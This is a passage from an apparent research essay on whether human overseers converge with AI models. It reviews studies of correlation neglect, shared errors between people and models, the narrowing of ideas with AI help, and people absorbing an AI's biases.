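Even an accurate model can mislead someone who treats its advice as more independent than it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who receives an AI recommendation that already takes a patient's test results into account. If she doesn't realise this, she may count the results twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

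Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI help into the value of what the AI adds to a person's knowledge and a penalty for combining the AI's information badly with her own. Extra information can't hurt a perfectly rational person on average, because she could always ignore it. But it can hurt someone who overlooks the overlap between the AI's information and her own, if the penalty is larger than the value of the new information.

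Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop this into a model of a person answering a yes-or-no question with AI help. The person and the AI each have cues, which are separate pieces of evidence about the answer. The overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Her awareness, from 0 to 1, is how much of that overlap she allows for. Her trust is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means full weight.

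A person with no awareness simply adds the two bodies of evidence together:

combined evidence = her evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

She answers yes if the total favours yes. The outcome depends on how much the AI knows and how much of that she already knew. Kong and colleagues describe three regions: impairment, where she would do best without the AI; complementarity, where she does best with it; and automation, where the AI does best without her.

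The following table applies their model to a reviewer who has ten equally informative cues, no awareness of the overlap and a trust of 1. The third column gives the number of separate cues someone would need to match her accuracy after she combines the evidence.

| AI's cues | Cues she already has | Worth of her combined judgement | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.3 cues | Reviewer alone (10) |
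| 3 | 3 | 8.9 cues | Reviewer alone (10) |
| 10 | 9 | 10.5 cues | Reviewer with AI |
| 20 | 9 | 18.8 cues | AI alone (20) |

In the first two rows, the AI has no cues that she lacks. When it has three cues, she counts those three twice and the other seven once. The noise in those three also counts twice, with no new evidence to offset it. The total weight is 13, the squared weights add up to 19, and 13²/19 is about 8.9. An AI with only one cue distorts her judgement less, so she is less accurate with the more capable AI.

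With no awareness, the AI can impair a reviewer only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, which is one half if she trusts the AI fully. The damage can also be small. If her ten cues make her right 76% of the time, the AI with three cues lowers her accuracy to about 75%.

Overconfidence may be a bigger problem for oversight. If the reviewer and the AI are equally capable, ignoring the overlap doesn't change her yes-or-no answers, but it makes her too sure of them. At an overlap of 0.9, someone who should be 75% sure will be about 89% sure. A reviewer who asks for a second opinion only when she is in doubt would ask too rarely.

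Kong and colleagues treat the overlap as fixed in each comparison, whereas convergence would increase it. The effect on the reviewer depends on whether she adds the AI's cues to her own or replaces her own with them. In the last row of the table, she has one cue that the AI lacks. If she learns five more of the AI's cues and keeps her own, she has 15 cues, the overlap rises from 45% to 70%, and her combined judgement improves from 18.8 cues to 19.4, even though she still counts the shared cues twice.

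Suppose instead that she learns the same five cues but stops using the one that only she had. The overlap is still 70%, and she is still more accurate on her own than she was before, because she uses 14 cues instead of ten. But she no longer uses any cue that the AI lacks, so if it weighs its evidence sensibly, she has no good grounds to overrule it. An overseer can therefore learn a great deal from a model without becoming a worse check on it, as long as she keeps using the information she had that the model lacked.

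Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker used either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a much smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates come from 315 of these workers, who answered each question alone before they saw the language model's response. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after they saw it.

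The workers would have been more accurate if they had switched to GPT-4o's answers more often. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would have given it (0.285). When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker switched to GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. Under a simulated rule that weighed the worker's confidence against the model's record, workers would have switched about 92% of the time and their accuracy would have risen from 85.1% to 87.7%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone.

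For Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers could read the model's explanation, which the rule didn't use, and this seems to have helped them decide when to believe the model. That is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that people can judge a model's reasoning and don't only defer to its reputation.

These workers don't seem to have been in danger of doing worse with the model than alone. Kong and colleagues estimate that the overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, the overlap would have had to exceed about 0.86 to make them worse, even if they had ignored it completely, which the data rule out. Discounting the model also protects people when the overlap is high, so an employer who trains overseers to trust a model more could do harm if the overseers have already converged with it.

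The workers were not professional overseers, though, and they used models that are now old. They saw the model's answer when they gave their final one, so the gain may reflect deference and is little evidence of whether their own judgement changed. The experiment supports the view that people benefit from AI help and often use too little of it, but it doesn't show what the overlap would be after a year of daily use.

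### How much independence people start with

The second argument against worrying about convergence is that people share many errors before they have a model to learn from. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

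Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But when programs did fail, they often failed together, with eight failing at once on some tests. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such joint failures to shared readings of ambiguous requirements, common design strategies and similar reasoning. A language model trained on human code may well have learned the same tendencies.

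This is a good reason not to assume that ρ starts at 0, but it doesn't show that convergence would do little harm. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions of a program can make a system more reliable even if their failures aren't independent. Knight and Leveson compared people with other people, who may resemble each other more than they resemble a language model.

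*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between people and models. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts, and used six image generators to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. They asked 136 people without specialist training, and four AI models that can interpret images, to say which pictures were real.

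The models tended to be right and wrong on the same pictures, with correlations between models of 0.66 to 0.84. The correlations between people and models were only 0.26 to 0.34. Two judges' errors are exactly as correlated as their correct answers, so these figures can serve as values of ρ.

All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors had been independent. But people were right on a little over half of the pictures that most of the models got wrong. Most of the models were wrong and the people were right on 18.8% of the pictures, while both groups were wrong on 15.2%. On another 10.4%, the models were right and the people were wrong.

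The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate of joint errors divided by the rate expected if the errors were independent. Most of the models were wrong on 34.0% of the pictures and the people on 25.6%, so independent errors would have coincided on about 8.7%. They coincided on 15.2%, a ratio of about 1.7. People and models did share errors, but far fewer than the models shared with each other.

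The explanations that people and models gave suggest why. People appealed to intuition in about one in five of their explanations, and to everyday experience about as often. The models almost never mentioned either. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models confidently called it real, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural-looking lighting and textures. An overseer who is converging with the models might stop using the participant's kind of knowledge, especially if she comes to expect every objection to rest on a visible defect.

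The low correlations between people and models could be partly due to luck. Each picture received fewer than three human judgements on average, and people did no better than chance on the most convincing fakes. People who guess make errors that look independent of everyone else's, but only because they don't know the answer. Professional reviewers guess less, so their errors might correlate more closely with a model's. Prior overlap probably also depends on the subject. In the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and almost none in moral reasoning.

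If professional overseers do start with a ρ of about 0.3, the reviewer whose error rate fell from 20% to 8% has become a slightly better safeguard, as the learning argument predicts. But another reviewer, whose error rate stays at 10%, catches 63 of the model's 100 errors at that ρ. She would catch only 14 to 31 if her errors became as strongly correlated with the model's as the errors of Tan and colleagues' four models were with one another.

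## Whether AI help narrows what people write and propose

Most experiments on whether AI help makes people more alike have looked at what they write and propose, not at the errors they make. Researchers ask people for stories, essays or ideas, let some of them use a language model, and check whether those people's outputs are more alike than the others'.

### How researchers measure similarity

To compare texts by meaning, researchers usually run each one through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow (a vector), and two arrows can be compared by their direction:

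similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

To get A · B, you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Dividing that sum by |A| times |B|, the lengths of the two arrows, gives the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose three red-teamers are testing a customer-service chatbot and each proposes one attack. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two, which measure how much the attack relies on impersonating a customer and how much it relies on hiding instructions in an uploaded file. Working alone, the three propose attacks with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). These vectors all have length 1, so their pairwise similarities are their dot products, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.47. A colleague rates the attacks 4, 5 and 6 out of 10.

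Then each of them asks a model for help, and it suggests something close to (0.6, 0.8) every time. They end up with attacks at (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), which the colleague rates 6, 7 and 7. Everyone's rating has improved, but the average similarity has risen to 0.97 and nobody tries pure impersonation any more. If the chatbot was weak against pure impersonation, the team's original attacks would have served it better, despite their lower ratings.

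Researchers also measure diversity without embeddings. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), an early study of essay writing, compressed all the essays from each group as a single file. Repeated phrases make a file easier to compress, and the essays people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, compressed more than those they wrote alone. Other researchers ask experts to judge how varied the ideas are. These methods can give different results, because two people can make the same point in different words.

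### How large the narrowing is

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives the best overall estimate of how much more alike people's work becomes when they use AI. This meta-analysis pools 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. The AI users' outputs were more alike (effect size d = 0.334), and de Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that a tendency to publish only positive results explained this.

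The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' average similarity divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much similarity varies within a group. The AI users' outputs were therefore about a third of a standard deviation more alike. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random output from an AI user will be more typical of its group than a random output from someone without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

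That effect is small, and it can't be converted into a number of lost ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that it may still matter because so many people use similar systems. That argument is weaker for a single red team of ten people, though somewhat stronger if every red team in the industry uses the same few models.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas under constraints, such as ways to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Red-teaming seems closer to the constrained tasks, since an attack has to work against a particular system. A few studies gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI. Some of the similarity seemed to carry over, but de Rooij and Biskjaer regard that result as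 tentative.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis, reached a much larger estimate of −0.86. The sign is negative because the meta-analysis measured diversity instead of similarity. Its statistic, Hedges' g, is d corrected for small samples. But it had only six results on diversity, from four studies with 1,017 participants, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. Without the most extreme result, the estimate shrinks to −0.66.

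The choice of studies probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. One of the four appears to have compared people's stories with stories by language models, which doesn't show what happens when people get help. De Rooij and Biskjaer also drew on almost another year of research and included visual art and more of the open-ended tasks in which narrowing is weaker, so their smaller estimate is the better guide.

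Holzner and colleagues found that laypeople's ideas became more creative with AI help, but those of academic and business participants did not improve detectably. Diversity fell at least as much in the academic samples, which included students, as it did overall. If this holds for professional overseers, AI help would make their ideas less varied and little more creative, but the evidence is only a handful of results.

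### Stories written with a model, and ideas after it is gone

The best-known study that Holzner and colleagues pooled is *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

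The raters judged the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, which here meant suitable for the audience and publishable. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser then compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points out of 100 with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five.

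These increases are small, but the scores don't vary much. Among people who wrote alone, the most and least typical stories were only 8.1 points apart, so the increases cover 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The stories written with AI help had also moved about four points towards GPT-4's ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

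Other early work also suggests that AI help narrows people's ideas. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that ideas from people using ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from people brainstorming without it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, Doshi, Hauser and other researchers have since found the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

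In all of these studies, people had the model's ideas in front of them or had just seen them, so the similarity could disappear once they worked without the model. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 university students. Every day for a week, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and solved a product-design problem. Thirty-one had ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6, and the other 30 never did. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they only listed uses for an object.

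| Day | ChatGPT available to one group? | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2–6 (average) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 7 | No | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 | No | 0.39 | 0.33 |

On the object task, most of the difference disappeared as soon as the students lost ChatGPT, which suggests they had been deferring to it. But a gap of 0.03 remained on day 7, and 0.06 on day 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists after the boost to creativity is gone.

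This is the closest that research on homogenization has come to a test of convergence, but the result is fragile. The gap was larger after a month without ChatGPT than after a day, which is odd unless the students kept using it on their own or the difference is mostly noise. Liu and colleagues also plotted the ideas on a two-dimensional map, where the two groups were about equally spread out on day 7 and the ChatGPT group was narrower only on day 30. They measured how closely the students' ideas resembled one another's, but to show that the students had picked up ChatGPT's way of thinking, they would have had to compare the later ideas with ChatGPT's own.

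### When AI ideas add variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result. They recruited 844 volunteers, many through a newsletter for creative professionals, and asked them for an unusual use for a common object such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked some example ideas. In the control group, all the examples came from earlier participants in the same group. In the other groups, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

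Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than the control group. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the gap was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Their ideas were no more creative than the control group's.

The control group explains much of the contrast with Doshi and Hauser. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment worked alone, whereas people in Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw each other's ideas, and their answers grew more alike over time. Ideas from ChatGPT interrupted that trend. Participants saw the AI ideas only among other ideas and didn't work with a chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who brainstorms with a model all day. But it is relevant to red teams that already share their ideas, since a few suggestions from a model might stop the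 members from copying each other.

*Who Thinks First?* (2026) also found no narrowing in an essay experiment. Some participants wrote without AI, some had an ordinary chatbot, and others had one of two chatbots that they first had to unlock. Essays were slightly more spread out in the chatbot groups (0.187 to 0.188) than in the group without AI (0.179). However, the groups' essays differed in content. Along the main dimension that separated the groups, essays from the ordinary chatbot group were further from the unaided essays than essays from the groups that had to unlock their chatbots.

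A shift like this could matter more for oversight than a narrowing of views. Ten reviewers can all move towards the model's view and still disagree with each other as much as before, so a study that measured only the distance between them would miss the shift.

### Whether everyday writing has become more alike

Sourati argues that models standardise expression and reasoning, and has also tested the claim about expression. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT came out. The rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50% in the comparisons where the drop was statistically significant.

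The models mostly kept the content. In 87% of cases, the similarity in meaning between the original and the rewritten text was above 0.95. A reviewer who has a model polish her report will therefore probably report the same flaws in a more standard style, which is fairly harmless. But in a long report, a model could drop the only sentence about a missing ownership check without changing the similarity score much.

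The figure of 21% to 50% describes what models do to a text, and it doesn't mean people's own writing has become that much more uniform. To study changes over time, Sourati and colleagues looked at Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance in complexity trended downwards in all three after ChatGPT's release. But it was already falling in the abstracts, and in the news articles the amount of AI-written text did not predict the decline. These trends also arise partly because the samples include texts written by models, so they can't show that people write more alike when they write without AI.

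Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared 372,793 applicants' college essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but less varied ideas, both within each essay and between essays, so style may be the wrong thing to measure. The applicants came from four American universities, according to the earlier version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*.

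A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which may have changed what applicants wrote about, and the trends were strongest among minority applicants. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI likewise made words more varied and ideas less varied.

Human and AI raters judged the later essays more creative. The varied wording seems to have hidden how similar the ideas were, even from raters who considered many essays together. A red team manager could make the same mistake if she read twenty attack reports and judged the range of attacks by the variety of the wording.

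### Why AI help makes ideas more alike

De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the narrowing to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing an example limits what people think of next. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) points out that fixation also happens when people work with each other, and suggests that ideas would stay more varied if the person did the main creative work and used the model for inspiration.

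But fixation makes a group's ideas more alike only if the examples resemble each other, since people who fixate on different examples can stay as far apart as before. Suppose two people working alone have a 2% chance of proposing the same idea, and each then has a 40% chance of adopting a model's suggestion instead of her own. The chance that they propose the same idea stays at 2% if the two suggestions also match 2% of the time, but rises to about 5% if the suggestions match 20% of the time.

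Even models from different companies tend to make similar suggestions. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people the same creativity tests, such as finding unusual uses for an object. Each model did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Dolan reports that when Wenger and Kenett made the models' output more random to get more variety, it turned into nonsense.

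KQED describes a larger test in which researchers put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each. One question was a request for help with thesis ideas, similar to what a researcher might ask when planning a study. Such tests cover only creative and open-ended requests, so they don't show that models resemble each other in everything they do.

Language models produce a narrow range of text partly because training favours common text. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, add that adjusting models towards answers people prefer can narrow their output further, and that the usual settings for generating text filter out less likely continuations. Newer models also learn partly from the output of older ones, and can pick up the same narrowness from it.

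### Whether the missing ideas were any good

Narrowing would do no harm if the lost ideas were bad. Moon and colleagues tested whether they were by looking for human ideas in regions that AI answers rarely reach, which they call "semantic blind spots". The term refers to ideas a model seldom produces, not cases it reliably gets wrong.

The researchers studied application essays, unusual uses for objects, and solutions to a problem between people. They measured how far each person's answer was from clusters of AI answers to the same prompt. If AI mostly leaves out bad ideas, the more distant answers should have been worse.

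Answers that were further from the AI answers did better on five of nine measures and about the same on the other four. The result was clearest for essays. Those one standard deviation further from the AI answers were rated a third of a standard deviation more creative. Distance from the AI answers was much more weakly linked to the writers' test scores and college grades.

Even when Moon and colleagues pooled answers from 66 models about what to do with a brick, people's ideas covered a wider range. They also found that people who worked with GPT-4 on uses for a fork produced a narrower range of ideas than people who had answered alone, though the researchers had recruited the two groups separately.

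This makes it harder to argue that homogenization only removes poor work. Still, a creative use for a brick only has to impress a rater. A red-teamer's attack has to work against a real system, so an original attack could still be useless.

### From similar ideas to shared errors

None of these experiments tested whether people who write or think more alike also miss the same problems. Two reviewers could submit nearly identical reports because both found all ten flaws in a program, so their similarity would reflect accuracy. Two others could write very different reports and still overlook the same flaw, such as a missing ownership check. Comparing the reports wouldn't reveal this, because neither mentions the flaw.

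The connection is closer for red-teamers, who can find only the weaknesses their attacks reach. But a team that tries a narrower range of attacks misses more weaknesses only if the attacks it dropped would have worked. It may even do better than before if the model is vulnerable to the attack that everyone now tries.

Researchers would have to measure similarity and errors in the same people to connect the two. A trial of convergence would already have reviewers check human-written code without the model's help. The researchers could also test whether the reviewers whose reports had moved furthest towards the model's missed more of the flaws that the model missed, after allowing for each reviewer's accuracy. If so, a change in someone's writing could be an easily measured early warning of convergence.

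Researchers could plant known weaknesses in a test system and count how many a whole red team misses with and without AI help. That would show whether the attacks people stop trying are ones the team needed to find those weaknesses. Until someone runs such studies, the evidence on whether people absorb a model's errors is a more direct guide to whether an overseer's judgement changes.

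## Whether people absorb a model's errors and keep them

The best way to test whether people absorb a model's errors is to take the model away and see what mistakes they make. Few experiments do this, and those that measure errors do so only minutes later.

### Errors that outlast the assistant

Vicente and Matute (2023) ran the clearest test in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the volunteers, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and the other half had the opposite rule. Volunteers had to judge at least five of six practice samples correctly to continue.

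Some volunteers then saw an AI's verdict above each sample. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers had chosen its verdicts in advance. The verdicts were correct for every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light. For those samples the verdict was always wrong, and anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students judged 60 samples, including ten that the AI got wrong. Students who had the AI's help misjudged 2.21 of those ten on average, compared with 0.69 for students working alone. This shows only that students deferred to the AI, because those with its help could always see its verdict.

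In the next two experiments, people also judged samples without the AI. In the second, 199 people judged 60 samples, with half of the people getting the AI's help, and then everyone judged 25 more alone. In the third, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Half had the AI first and half had it second, and the screen showed whether it was on.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test with 243 people, including a group that never had the AI. That group and some of the people who had the AI began by reading a warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. This time the AI made its errors on samples with 60% dark cells.

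The table gives error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2023 | AI, then alone (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| Second, 2023 | Alone throughout (99) | 6% | 5% |
| Third, 2023 | AI, then alone (98) | 37% | 33% |
| Third, 2023 | Alone, then AI (99) | 7% | 37% |
| Third, 2026 | AI without a warning, then alone (84) | 35% | 24% |
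| Third, 2026 | AI with a warning, then alone (81) | 32% | 15% |
| Third, 2026 | Alone throughout (78) | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment of 2023, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while people could see its verdicts and by 13 points afterwards, so a little under half of the effect remained. In the third experiment, almost all of the effect remained. The AI gave the wrong verdict on a quarter of the samples in the third experiment, compared with a sixth in the second, which may have given people more practice at giving the wrong answer.

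If the people in the second experiment had been checking the AI's work in the final phase without seeing its verdicts, those who had always worked alone would have missed 5% of its errors, and those who had worked with it would have missed 18%. Applying the joint-error formula to all the final samples that had a right answer gives an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.12 for those who had always worked alone and 0.30 for those who had worked with the AI. These values are rough because they come from rounded error rates.

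### Why carelessness is a poor explanation

Two results count against the explanation that people who had relied on the AI had stopped looking closely. Vicente and Matute consider it because it can take time to return to slow, careful judgement. Careless people should also make mistakes on other samples that are just as hard. A sample with 60% dark cells has the same margin between the colours as one with 40%, but people who had used the AI in the 2023 study misjudged only 1% to 2% of the 60% samples once they were alone. If careful judgement were gradually returning, errors should also have declined, but they showed no significant decline over the 40 unaided samples in the third experiment.

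A better explanation is that they had moved the line between positive and negative. The unaided phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind the AI had never judged. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.91 of these five in the category its bias favoured, compared with 2.15 for people who had always worked alone. In the third, the averages were 3.72 for people who had already used the AI and 2.65 for those who had not yet.

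An overseer who had only memorised a model's verdicts would repeat its errors only on cases like those she saw it judge. If the model has changed the standard she judges by, she can make the same kind of error on new cases. For example, a reviewer who no longer notices missing ownership checks in an assistant's invoice code might also overlook them in a messaging feature that the assistant never worked on.

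People varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment of 2023, the unaided error rate averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some people must have repeated the AI's error on most of the samples while others hardly ever did. If convergence among overseers is this uneven, a team might still catch most errors, provided one objection is enough to stop a release. But it could be hard to identify the people who have converged. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and their trust in AI did not predict how often they repeated its error, although it had in the earlier experiments.

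The 2026 experiment is weak evidence that the warning reduced the errors people kept, though Vicente and Matute conclude that it did. Without the AI, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had always worked alone, and the warned group did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives better support, with unaided error rates of about 14% among warned people and 28% among unwarned people. The warning did not clearly stop people in either experiment from judging the ambiguous samples as the AI would have.

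No other laboratory appears to have repeated these tests. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, calls the design "almost flawless" as psychology but says it has very limited implications for physicians, because no medical professionals took part. The disease was also invented, so participants had no experience of their own to compare with the AI's verdicts.

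The 2023 paper describes the influence as lasting "in the long term", which goes well beyond its evidence. In the 2026 paper's experiment, the whole task took about 13 minutes, so people made their unaided errors within minutes of the AI's last verdict. The 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. One case study is weak evidence, but it suggests that experts can also adopt a model's criteria.

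### Judgements that drift before the answer appears

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) separated convergence from deference in another way, by keeping the AI in place but having people answer before they saw its answer.

In one experiment, people looked at a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on those answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The people's answers were inconsistent, so the classifier could predict them better by relying on their slight lean towards "sad".

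Glickman and Sharot then had another 50 people judge 150 sets alone, followed by 300 with the classifier. For each of the 300, people gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's choice and could then change their answer. They called 49.9% of the sets sad when judging alone. With the classifier, the share they called sad in their initial answers was 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last.

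Participants can't have been copying the classifier's answer for that set, because they hadn't seen it yet, but they might have been anticipating it. Someone who expects the classifier to label the faces "sad" may choose "sad" to avoid a disagreement, even if her own impression of the faces hasn't changed. Because participants had the classifier throughout, this experiment is weaker evidence than Vicente and Matute's that people keep an error, but it does show that the error grows with exposure.

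When people saw other participants' answers instead of the classifier's, their first answers hardly changed, partly because those participants were less biased than the classifier and partly because people treat an AI differently. When Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier as another person, "sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, the figure was 54.6%. An overseer whose job is to doubt the model might be less influenced by knowing that an answer came from an AI, but she could still learn from a pattern she sees hundreds of times.

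The researchers also asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms, for 30 trials each, and again answered first. One algorithm was always right, one was erratic, and one overestimated by about 25 points on average. People's own estimates rose by about two points with the biased algorithm, and their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 with the accurate one. In follow-ups where people used only one algorithm for longer, the biased algorithm raised their estimates by about five points and the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points.

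This supports the argument that moving towards a model can be learning, and it suggests that people absorb good and bad habits in much the same way. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. So a reviewer who is sure she has picked up only her assistant's strengths could easily be wrong.

Language models are right on most cases and consistently wrong on a few, so an overseer might learn from their correct verdicts and pick up their errors at the same time. Glickman and Sharot tested accurate and biased algorithms separately. Vicente and Matute used an AI that gave both correct verdicts and consistent errors, but their task was so easy that people had almost nothing to gain from the correct verdicts. An experiment with a harder task could measure whether the errors people stop making outnumber those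 they pick up from the model, and whether joint errors rise or fall as a result.

In one further experiment, Glickman and Sharot did remove the AI's output before the final test. People looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for 1.5 seconds at a time. White men made up 85% of the pictures. Afterwards, people chose a White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

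People's own judgement changed, but the question had no certain answer, and they repeated the task straight after seeing the pictures. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last.

### Opinions and advice from language models

Most of those experiments used simple or fictitious systems, but in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested a writing assistant built on a language model. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. Its suggestions changed the opinions in the posts and the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards.

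The survey came after the writing task, so the shift was more than accepting a suggested sentence. But participants weren't surveyed again later, and they may have persuaded themselves by writing the argument out, whoever suggested it. An opinion about social media also isn't an error, though many safety judgements are closer to opinions than to counting cells. If an assistant drafts a red-teamer's report and describes a failure as minor, she may come to agree.

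Most of the more recent work with language models doesn't test how people judge new cases alone after reading a model's advice. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), for example, measured only how people revised an answer after reading a model's analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, although all but one of the models also did some harm.

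*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states that people who work alongside AI tend to adopt its biases "as their own". It cites hiring experiments in which people followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. But those people were working with the system when they chose, so deference would explain the result even if they had not adopted its biases. If people absorb errors in the same way, an overseer would be most at risk from a model whose errors are too modest to make her suspicious.

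The longest follow-up among these experiments with language models is still Liu and colleagues' test, which measured how similar students' ideas were a month after they lost access to ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so it would be risky to assume that errors last as long as similar ideas do.

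Agreement with an AI's error is also poor evidence of where the error came from. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice from an AI kept their answer 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, a second person who had not seen the advice rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

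So in more than half of those cases, someone made the AI's mistake independently. The 80% and 47% measure different things, since everyone counted in the 80% had already found the right answer. But without a baseline, researchers could mistake many errors that people already shared with the AI for errors they picked up from it.

### Individuals who gain while the group loses

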